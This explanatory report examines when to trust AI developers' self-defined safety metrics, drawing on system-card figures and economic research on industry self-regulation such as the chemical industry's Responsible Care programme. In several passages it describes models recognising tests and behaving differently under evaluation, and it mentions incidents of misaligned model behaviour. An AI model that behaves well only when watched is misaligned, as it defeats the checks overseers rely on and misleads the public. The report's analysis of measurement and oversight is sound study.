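# When to trust safety metrics that AI developers define themselves: the evidence from industry self-regulation

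## What a developer-defined safety metric is, and what it would mean to trust one

A developer-defined safety metric is a safety score for which the company that built the product chose the rule, the test, the grader or the pass mark. AI companies publish such scores in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that they release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gives an overall harmless response rate of 94.67%, the share of harmful test requests for which the model's answer "did not facilitate the requested harm". Companies in other industries, including chemical makers, carmakers and nuclear operators, have also set their own standards and reported how well they met them, some for decades. Researchers have measured when this improved safety and when it served mainly as cover.

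### Four choices behind one number

The rule behind the 94.67% is Anthropic's Usage Policy, which lists the uses of its models that the company prohibits. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

The test prompts come from what Anthropic calls its standard set of safety evaluations and span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also chose to run the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's message) and without the extra safeguards it applies to the product on sale. When it added the system prompt from its consumer website, the rate rose to 99.53%. The card includes both figures, and a reader judging the model's safety has to decide which one describes the situation that matters.

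The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer breaks the rule. Anthropic describes its grading here as "deliberately conservative", meaning that it errs on the side of flagging too much. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. The grader counted many such answers as failures because they included procedural detail, even where the model had actively discouraged drug use.

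The remaining element is the pass mark, the score below which the company would hold the model back or change it. Anthropic publishes none alongside the 94.67%. It does publish the scores of four earlier models, all of them higher, including Claude Opus 5 at 96.34% and Claude Mythos 5 at 97.09%. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1. That may well have been reasonable, since on the consumer website it did about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5. But outsiders cannot tell from these figures what score would have stopped the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, has a similar complaint about the model's successor, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Anthropic gathers data on dangerous capabilities and then decides whether the model has crossed a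 threshold. He asks how high the biology test scores would have had to be to trigger the next threshold. He also thinks that most of these decisions turn out well.

Anthropic therefore made all four choices behind this line. Outside organisations ran some of the other tests in the card, but Anthropic ran most in-house. Other developers do much the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a "safe completion rate" that OpenAI measures against its own policies.

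### How the choices move the score

Suppose a company puts 1,000 harmful requests to its model, and 50 of the answers, or 5%, break the company's rule. The grader catches 60% of these violations and raises no false alarms, so it flags 30 answers and misses 20. The company then reports 97% compliance when the true rate is 95%, even though nobody has lied. The 20 missed answers are false passes, which are unsafe items that the test records as safe.

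In general, if *v* is the true share of violations, *s* the share of violations that the grader catches and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, then

reported violations = *v* × *s* + (1 − *v*) × *f*.

In this example, the grader would flag 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0, or 3%, of the answers. An outsider who knew how often the grader erred could divide 3% by 0.6 to recover the true 5%. Without that knowledge, the outsider could not rule out that even a correct figure was an accident. If the grader missed the same 20 violations but also flagged 20 acceptable answers, the errors would cancel out and the company would report exactly 95%, although 20 of its 50 flags were wrong.

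Now suppose the company rewrites its policy to allow safety tips for drug users, like the injection advice above, and 20 of the 50 violations were tips of this kind. Only 30 answers now break the rule. If the grader still catches 60% of violations, it flags 18, and reported compliance rises to 98.2% even though the model and its answers have not changed.

A different choice of test items can have the same effect. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 requests were hard ones, on which the model breaks the rule 21% of the time, and 800 were easy ones, on which it does so 1% of the time. That gives 42 violations on the hard requests and 8 on the easy ones, for the same total of 50 as before. With 100 hard requests and 900 easy ones there would be 30 violations, and with 500 of each there would be 110.

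| Invented case | True violations per 1,000 | Violations caught | Reported compliance | True compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 50 | 30 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Looser rule | 30 | 18 | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Fewer hard requests | 30 | 18 | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| More hard requests | 110 | 66 | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| New model with subtler violations | 60 | 24 | 97.6% | 94.0% |

Only the last row has a different model. This model breaks the original rule more often, but its violations are harder to spot and the grader catches only 40% of them, so the reported score goes up even though the model is worse. An imperfect test ranks models correctly only if the grader is about equally good at catching each model's mistakes.

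Real tests change in all of these ways. *Section 8*, a published summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for its earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, lists a new test category for illegal and controlled substances. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from the illegal substances domain, so most of the apparent decline would disappear without those prompts. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Scoring rules matter too. In one example from capability testing, a weaker model answered certain questions that Claude Fable 5 declined. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

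Developers have good reasons to replace tests that every new model passes, and some of the changes make the tests stricter, so these changes are not evidence of bad faith. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) with 16 new scenarios, and it now grades partial help towards a harmful result as harmful. But the changes make it harder for outsiders to follow a score over time. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests, and OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores in its past cards.

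### Two ways a metric can fail

A company can misstate a metric or report it selectively, for example by running ten tests and publishing seven, or by no longer publishing a number once it turns unflattering. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best broad evidence on what AI developers leave out. It scores 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of data workers. The developers' own reporting was sparse, and on bias and environmental impact it was declining. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help with product adoption or legal compliance.

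This is consistent with selective reporting but doesn't prove it. A developer that publishes nothing about bias may have hidden a bad result or may never have run the test. The study also left out joint evaluations with outside bodies on matters such as biological weapons, which developers may report more fully. Anthropic published the 94.67% figure even though it makes the new model look worse than its old ones, and explained where the decline came from, which is some evidence that it reported that particular result honestly.

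Honest reporting does not help, however, if the metric fails to track harm. The grading counts the injection advice as a failure, yet a public health worker might say that the advice prevents infections. If so, a model trained to score higher would do more harm. Metrics that miss dangerous behaviour are more worrying. A rule may not cover the behaviour at all, or the test prompts may look nothing like what malicious users type. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, and this may change how it behaves. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and the problem it creates has few parallels in older industries. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure is then no longer an adequate remedy, because a company can publish everything it measured and still have measured only how the model acts under test.

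The surest way to find out whether a metric tracks harm is to compare it with the harm itself, such as emissions, injuries or accidents. AI developers have less of this outcome data than factories do, but they have some. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the harmless response rates would have had no reason to expect this change.

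### What trust means

For an outsider, trust in a safety metric is the degree to which a better score should make them expect less harm. Suppose an outsider thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and knows that 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones pass a certain test. Of 100 such products, 45 would be safe and pass, and 15 would be unsafe and pass, so a pass should raise the outsider's confidence that the product is safe from 50% to 75%. If 90% of unsafe products also passed, a pass should leave that confidence at 50%, even if the company ran the test sincerely.

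A safety metric is useful to the extent that safe products pass it more often than unsafe ones. Both kinds of failure narrow that difference. A firm that may choose which tests to publish can nearly always find one that its product passes, and a grader that misses subtle violations lets unsafe products through. A company's good character is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful metric, since an honest firm may publish a worthless one, and a firm with every reason to exaggerate its product's safety may publish a useful one if somebody can catch it exaggerating.

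### Self-regulation and its three supports

In self-regulation, a firm or industry body sets and enforces its own rules, beyond what the law requires. In the simplest form, a single firm writes the standard, checks its own compliance and decides what to do about failures. Most AI safety metrics take this form, as do safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do at each level. Rost classes the voluntary commitments of leading AI laboratories as "self-governance" and considers their institutional design the weakest of six AI governance arrangements, though the ratings are one analyst's judgment.

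An industry body, such as a trade association, can instead write one standard for all its members and discipline those that fall short. Under government supervision, the industry body still writes and enforces the rules, but a public agency reviews them, oversees enforcement and can step in when enforcement fails. Regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules if self-regulation fails, may put pressure on firms even where no agency supervises them. Actual arrangements often mix these forms. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework that explains how it meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

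Three safeguards could make a self-regulatory metric more trustworthy. The first is independent standard-setting, in which the rule and the pass mark are chosen by someone who does not gain when the product passes. The second is third-party monitoring, in which an organisation other than the firm being judged does the measuring or checks it. The third is a sanction for failing the standard or misreporting, such as a fine, expulsion, lost sales or a blocked release.

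The supports address different problems, and one can be present without the others. If an outside laboratory measures carefully against a standard that the firm has made too lax, this prevents misreporting, but the metric still does not track harm. A strict independent standard is of little use if the firm grades itself against it in private. A penalty for bad results gives the firm a reason to hide them if nobody checks. Monitoring also has limits, since Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report authoritatively on some matters, such as where their training data came from.

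Political theorists have a related account of accountability, which Rost takes from the scholar Mark Bovens. It requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. Rost finds all three conditions in how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later order a recall or withdraw the device's authorisation.

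Several kinds of research bear on whether the supports improve outcomes in practice. Theoretical models predict what a firm would report given its incentives, and derive how a reader aware of those incentives should respond, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. Statistical studies compare plants and firms inside a voluntary programme with others outside it. Firms that choose to join differ from those that do not, so a plain comparison is misleading and the studies have to account for self-selection. Field experiments avoid this problem by assigning inspection rules at random, but they usually cover one industry in one place. Where someone has independently measured what a firm also reported, the gap between the two figures gives the size of the misreporting, though often not its cause. Case histories can trace how a scheme held up or broke down over many years, but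 they do not show what would have happened otherwise. Reviews gather results from many programmes and can reveal whether the findings depend on who took the measurements.

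## What theory predicts about firms that mark their own work

A company that holds itself to a higher safety standard than the law requires usually works more slowly or loses sales as a result. Economists who study self-regulation therefore first ask what the company gets in return, and then whether it could get the same benefit while giving up less by only appearing to meet the standard.

### Shared reputation and the threat of a law

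Altruism probably explains little of why firms regulate themselves. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) argues that shareholders tend to remove managers who give profits away, and that cheaper rivals drive out the companies that keep such managers. He considers outside pressure a more likely motive. Legislators may impose costly rules, and consumers, neighbours and campaigners can organise boycotts, sue, or delay permits for new plants.

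Outsiders usually can't tell clean firms from dirty ones. If they could, they would direct this pressure at the dirty ones, and each firm would have its own reason to improve. Instead, they blame the whole industry or single out its largest and most visible members. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. A careful firm in such an industry suffers for its rivals' accidents, so it has a reason to want higher standards for everyone. AI developers are in much the same position if a disaster with one company's model would bring new rules for all of them.

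### Cutting pollution to forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the threat of a law as a game in three stages. The firms in an industry first choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. After seeing this, consumers decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules. Organising takes effort, because consumers have to learn how the pollution affects them and agree on what to demand. The firms can take advantage of this by voluntarily cutting just enough pollution that consumers don't find lobbying worth the effort.

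Suppose a law would bring pollution controls worth 100 to the public, after allowing for higher prices, but the public would have to spend 30 on organising and 10 on lobbying to get it passed. That would leave the public with 60. Now suppose the firms first adopt controls worth 70. If the public still campaigned for a law, it might end up with controls worth 108 in total, but it would have spent 30 on organising and 8 on lobbying, which is less than before because it would have less to gain. That would leave it with 70, which it already has, so it stays out of politics. The law would have been stricter, but the public is better off by 10 without it, and the firms avoid both the stricter controls and the lobbying.

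In this invented case, if organising cost 90 or more, the public would gain nothing from a fight even if the firms had made no effort, so the firms would make none. If organising cost very little, the firms might have to offer so much that they would rather risk the law. Voluntary effort is therefore greatest when the threat is real but not overwhelming.

Maxwell and colleagues prove that when firms do forestall a law in this way, both they and the public do better than if the firms had done nothing and the law had followed. They assume mainly that lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Otherwise, voluntary controls could weaken the public's threat to fight, and the public could lose. The public could also lose if the government subsidised consumer groups so generously that firms gave up on voluntary controls and waited for the law. Even when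 the public gains, the controls may be weaker than would be best for society. Consumers are numerous and each leaves the lobbying to others, so the political process produces controls that are too weak, and voluntary controls may be weaker still.

The assumption that matters most for safety metrics is that the public can see what firms have done and that firms cannot reverse it. Suppose that in the example above the firms announce controls worth 70, which would have left the public better off than fighting, but adopt controls worth only 40. If the public believes the announcement, it does not fight and gets 40, when it could have had 60 by fighting.

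Maxwell and colleagues also looked for an effect of regulatory threat in American data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992. They used membership of two conservation groups as a sign of how easily a state's residents could organise. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers corrected for the possibility that pollution affects membership. This fits the theory, though such states may also press firms in other ways, and the companies reported the releases themselves.

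### Free riders and laggards

When a whole industry shares a reputation, a firm benefits from its rivals' efforts even if it makes none of its own, so it can free-ride. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms that act separately forestall a law in fewer cases than firms that coordinate, because each would rather leave the effort to the others. They still make some voluntary effort, since a firm will contribute a little if the joint effort would fail without it. Lenox suggests that large firms keep industry programmes going because they have the most to lose if the programmes fail.

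Trade associations can coordinate self-regulation and give members a badge for signing up to a code. The badge brings members private benefits, such as being able to cite the code in court as evidence that they took reasonable care. A polluter with a high risk of lawsuits benefits more from this than a clean firm, so the worst performers may be the most eager to join, a problem economists call adverse selection.

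Suppose the badge is worth 10 to a clean firm and 30 to a dirty one, and following the code would cost the clean firm 5 and the dirty one 40. If the association expels members who break the code, the clean firm joins and the dirty one stays out, so outsiders can use the badge to tell them apart. If the association never checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the code and gains 30. The clean firm may still join, but outsiders can no longer learn much from its badge. Members may also make less effort after joining, because the badge protects them whether or not they do.

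Lenox's main example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which let members monitor themselves for its first decade and had no history of expelling any. He also cites a comparison he and Jennifer Nash made of four trade-association programmes. The programmes that had expelled members avoided adverse selection, while the less successful ones had expelled nobody. With only four programmes, other differences between them could explain this, and Lenox calls his explanation speculation.

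Some sociologists expect fewer problems, arguing that firms that meet regularly come to share norms and comply without formal penalties because they fear being shamed by their peers. Expulsion can remove a laggard from a programme, but it has no effect on free riders that never joined, and antitrust law prevents members from boycotting outsiders.

### Why an industry's own inspectors look less often

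An industry body with real powers could impose the missing penalties, but it may not want to. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body of the kind that polices stockbrokers. A broker invests a customer's money, and only the broker sees how the investment turned out. If it did well, the broker can report that it did badly and keep the difference. Customers can rely on the industry body to investigate bad reports and punish liars, or they can promise the broker a large enough fee for reporting a good result that the broker gains nothing by lying.

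Brokers much prefer fees to investigations, so a body that serves their interests investigates less often than customers would choose, and customers have to pay higher fees to make up for it. The brokers still compete with one another, but their joint control of enforcement gives them market power. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the body sets lower penalties than customers would want and might investigate less when investigations become cheaper.

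The possibility of government enforcement changes this. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In the main version, one investment in four succeeds, and an investigation costs the industry body 10 and the government 40. Without the government, the industry body would investigate 32% of bad reports, giving the industry a payoff of 17 and customers a payoff of 7. But the government acts in customers' interests and can add its own investigations after seeing what the industry body does.

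| Industry body investigates | Government's best reply | Industry's payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 67% of reports | 8 | 6 |
| 32% of reports | A further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% of reports | None | 11 | 13 |

The industry body does best by investigating 67% of reports itself. The government would have chosen the same rate, so it never has to act, and customers end up with a payoff of 13 instead of 7.

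Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people play versions of this game in pairs for ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the predicted choices. By the last rounds 50–60% did, compared with 11% for random play, which is moderate support for the theory. Players in the government's role nearly always found the best reply by the end, but those in the industry's role often failed to think a step ahead. The experiment took its payoffs from the theory, so it could not test whether real industries face such payoffs.

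The good result depends on the government seeing how rigorous the industry body really is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) covers the case where the government can check this only afterwards. If the industry body announces that it will investigate 67% of reports and the government believes it, the body can quietly investigate only 32% and raise the industry's payoff from 11 to 17. A government that expects this ignores the announcement and investigates 67% of reports itself. The industry body then does nothing, and the payoffs fall to 8 and 6, which is worse for both sides. In an experiment with 216 people, 75–85% of pairs ended up making the choices the model predicts.

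Van Koten concludes that it could be enough for the government to verify that the industry body does what it announced, and to punish the body when it doesn't, without inspecting every firm. An AI developer's safety framework is also an announcement about future checks. By the same reasoning, an outsider should want to know whether the company ran the tests it promised before asking how the model scored.

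A weak industry body can also displace other forms of discipline. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), customers can punish a suspect firm through its reputation, but the industry's own investigations can replace this punishment. This may benefit the firms but harm their customers.

### When misreporting pays

Behind all of these models is a simple condition. If *G* is what a firm gains from a false report, *p* the chance that it pays a penalty for it and *F* the size of the penalty, then misreporting pays when

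*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose that a company would gain $10 million by recording a failed safety test as a pass. There is a 50% chance that anybody repeats the test, a 20% chance that the repeat exposes the lie, and a 50% chance that a penalty then follows. The overall probability of a penalty, *p*, is the product of these, or 5%. If the penalty is $50 million, the expected cost of lying is $2.5 million, so the company comes out $7.5 million ahead on average. Lying would stop being profitable if the penalty rose to $200 million or *p* rose to 20%.

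A larger penalty can offset a lower chance of detection only up to a point, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If this company were worth $100 million, no fine could deter it at a *p* of 5%, and the chance of punishment would have to be at least 10%. *F* can include lost customers as well as fines. The condition assumes that the company cares only about average profit, but many people won't lie even when lying is profitable, and many managers fear a scandal more than its expected cost would justify.

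The condition applies only to conduct that somebody punishes. A company that chooses an easy test and reports the result accurately has not lied, so *p* is close to zero and almost any gain makes the choice worthwhile. Stricter penalties for false figures could even lead companies to choose favourable tests instead of misreporting results.

### What the score leaves out

A company can also make a metric less reliable by working hard to raise its score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing, and speaking.

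In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each. With two tasks, the worker's pay is

*w* = *b* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂,

where *b* is a fixed wage, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rewards for each. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, *a*₂ is zero. When attention to one task leaves less for the other, every increase in *a*₁ draws effort away from the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the employer has a good measure of the first task. This works only if the worker will put some effort into both tasks without a bonus.

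Suppose a safety team at an AI company has 100 hours to divide between the kinds of harmful request in the company's published test and dangerous behaviour that no test covers. In each area, the units of harm it prevents equal ten times the square root of the hours it spends there. An even split prevents about 71 units in each area, or 141 in total. If managers reward only the published score, the team spends all 100 hours on the tested requests and prevents 100 units of harm there and none elsewhere. The score improves, but the total harm prevented falls by almost a third.

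As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For instance, a developer could have one team work on the published tests and another look for untested dangers, without judging the second team by any score.

The metric also becomes weaker evidence once it is a target, an effect often called Goodhart's law. When little depends on a score, it may track safety well, because careful companies do well on both. Once sales or permission to release depend on it, companies look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may not make their products any safer. In the earlier example, a pass raised an outsider's confidence that a product was safe from 50% to 75%, because 90% of safe products passed and only 30% of unsafe ones did. If makers of unsafe products learn to prepare for the test until 70% of them pass, a pass raises that confidence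 only to 56%.

### How much one pass should count for

The freedom to choose which results to publish has an effect that anyone can calculate. Suppose that an outsider thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the developer runs the test once and the model passes, the probability that it is safe is

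0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.826, or about 83%.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes any pass. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least one 67% of the time. The probability that a model with a published pass is safe is then 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. With ten versions it would be 53%, hardly better than no test. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same arithmetic to research in which many teams study the same question and attention goes to whichever team reports a positive result.

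The problem is that developers can publish only selected results, since extra tests are very informative when all the results are published. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) similarly argues that repeated positive findings make a scientific claim more credible.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that it is safe |
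|---|---|---|---|
| One test run, and passed | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| At least one pass in five | Over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
| Exactly one pass in five | 0.003% | 41% | Under 0.01% |
| Exactly four passes in five | 20% | 0.6% | 97% |
| Five passes in five | 77% | 0.03% | 99.96% |

If a developer's model passed one test and failed four, the developer could publish only the pass. An outsider who knew about the other four tests would then put the probability that the model was safe at 60%, while one who didn't would put it at 83%. If the developer published all five results, both would be almost certain that the model was unsafe.

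These figures assume the outsider knows how often safe and unsafe models pass, the developer reports each published result truthfully, and it publishes a pass whenever it has one. They also assume the five results are independent, so an unsafe model that passes one version is no more likely than any other unsafe model to pass the next. If the versions are nearly identical, the developer gains less by running several and choosing which to publish, and the answer lies between 60% and 83%.

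Dependence also makes a full set of passes less reassuring. Suppose that one unsafe model in ten recognises every version as a test and behaves well throughout, while the other nine pass each version 11% of the time. Unsafe models still pass a single test 20% of the time on average. But about 10% of them now pass all five, so a full set of passes raises the outsider's confidence to 89% instead of 99.96%. More tests of the same kind would barely help, because almost all the unsafe models that pass the first five would pass the others too.

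### Predictions that data can test

If programmes that offer a badge but impose no penalties attract poor performers, their members should start out no cleaner or safer than comparable non-members and should improve no faster. Members of programmes that expel firms should do better. If shame and shared norms change how firms behave, as the sociologists argue, members should improve even in programmes that have never expelled anyone.

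If firms act mainly to prevent a law, their voluntary efforts should grow as a law becomes more likely and fade when the threat passes. But firms may also stop once a law looks certain, so a weak response to a strong threat would not by itself refute the theory.

The deterrence condition implies that firms will report better figures than independent measurements show, and that the gap will be widest where checks are rare and penalties are small. False readings should cluster just inside the legal limit, where a small misstatement turns a failure into a pass. When a firm chooses and pays its own inspector, the inspector has little to gain by finding fault, so inspectors should report more failures when someone else chooses and pays them.

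The multitask argument implies that when rewards depend on a score, the score will improve more than the harm it is meant to measure. If firms can also choose which tests to publish, the published results should look better than the full set of results.

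## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes: the chemical industry and others

The most complete tests of these predictions are studies of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code of conduct. American chemical plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the government every year, whether or not they belong to the programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members on the same outcome measure.

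### A code without outside checks

Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and the Bhopal disaster caused much of the decline. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and the association made participation a condition of membership.

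Members promised to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

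Each company also graded itself in an annual self-assessment, which its chief executive signed and sent to the association. The association had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the reviewers looked at whether a company had suitable systems, but did not audit its emissions or look for breaches of the law.

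Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after peer review began, 25% of plants were willing and able to share the information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

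In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by outside auditors from 2005. The years before 2005 therefore show what self-regulation did with no outside monitoring and no sanction in practice, and the later years show what monitoring added while the sanction was still missing.

### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's releases of 246 chemicals from the federal Toxics Release Inventory and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size and branch of the industry would normally release each year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

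When the programme began, members were larger and better known than non-members. They were also dirtier than comparable firms, as the theory of adverse selection predicts for a badge with no penalties behind it. From 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly on this score than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also compared the periods before and after the programme started. The yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

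The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox repeated the analysis with fixed effects, which in effect compares each firm only with itself at other times, members' slower improvement relative to similar firms was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this analysis was based on little information. The before-and-after result still held with fixed effects. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

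### Self-selection and instruments

Self-selection can distort such a comparison in either direction. Suppose an industry has 100 plants that are hard to clean up and cut pollution by 2% a year, and 100 easy ones that cut it by 6%. A programme that has no effect attracts 80 of the hard plants and 20 of the easy ones. Its members cut pollution by an average of 2.8% a year and non-members by 5.2%, so the programme seems to do harm. If it had attracted mostly easy plants, it would have seemed to work.

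Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size, but not for a manager's private knowledge that a plant will be expensive to fix. One remedy is an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found candidate instruments by using the fact that a firm joins with all its plants, while pollution comes from individual plants. Their example is Dow Chemical. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care adds less to the company's costs, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the New Jersey rules give Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana.

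In the simplest case, the calculation is

effect of membership = difference in pollution ÷ difference in membership.

Suppose 60% of plants are members when their sister plants face strict local rules, and 40% when their sister plants do not. If plants in the first group pollute 2% more, and the rules affect them only through membership, then a 20-point rise in membership produces a 2% rise in pollution. Membership therefore raises pollution by 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%.

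The method gives a wrong answer if the instrument affects pollution by any other route, as it would if Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana. Statistical tests can expose some bad instruments, but as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge, no test can prove that an instrument is good. For firms with a single plant, they had to use other instruments, such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. These seem easier to doubt, since firms that joined the association early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution.

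### The estimated rise in pollution

The version Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. Pollution per employee, a rough way to allow for changes in output, rose by 15.1%.

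In their earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the main estimate is much smaller, a rise of about 5% in air pollution per employee (95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise). Some of the draft's other calculations put the rise at 7–9%. The published version's larger sample may explain part of the change, but the estimate is imprecise, since it tripled between versions. Both versions found that membership brought no meaningful reduction in pollution.

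The draft also shows how much self-selection can distort the comparison. Before the correction, members appeared to pollute about 20% more per employee than non-members with similar measured characteristics, and the correction removed most of that gap. Firms that found it hard to cut pollution seem to have been the most eager to join. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect differ from plant to plant, they found a statistically significant reduction in only about 1% of cases among members. Most of these cases were at the dirtiest plants, which may have had the most to learn from others.

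One explanation for why joining a pollution programme would increase pollution is that members faced less pressure from regulators and the public. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the best indicator of a regulator's attitude because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. The industry's shared reputation also benefited. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. Regulators and the public may have relaxed because they treated membership as a sign of good conduct, which it was not for pollution.

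### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they linked 2,963 chemical plants to federal records of workplace accidents from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for self-selection, they estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%.

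This is the best evidence that Responsible Care did any good, but it deserves some caution. The estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The estimate also implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members actually had, which is hard to believe of firms in the same industry. When the economists instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction shrank from 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants to 0.66.

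Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that falls under strict federal air rules, is also open to argument. They reasoned that a firm that has to cut these emissions anyway can join the programme at little extra cost, and that equipment for cutting them, such as an incinerator on a chimney, does not prevent falls or explosions. Li and colleagues expected a high share to discourage firms from joining, because these firms would already be paying for controls, but found no significant link between the share and joining in data from 1995 to 2010. They also found no significant effect of membership on accidents in that later period. The programme may have helped only in its early years, or other chemical firms may have caught up.

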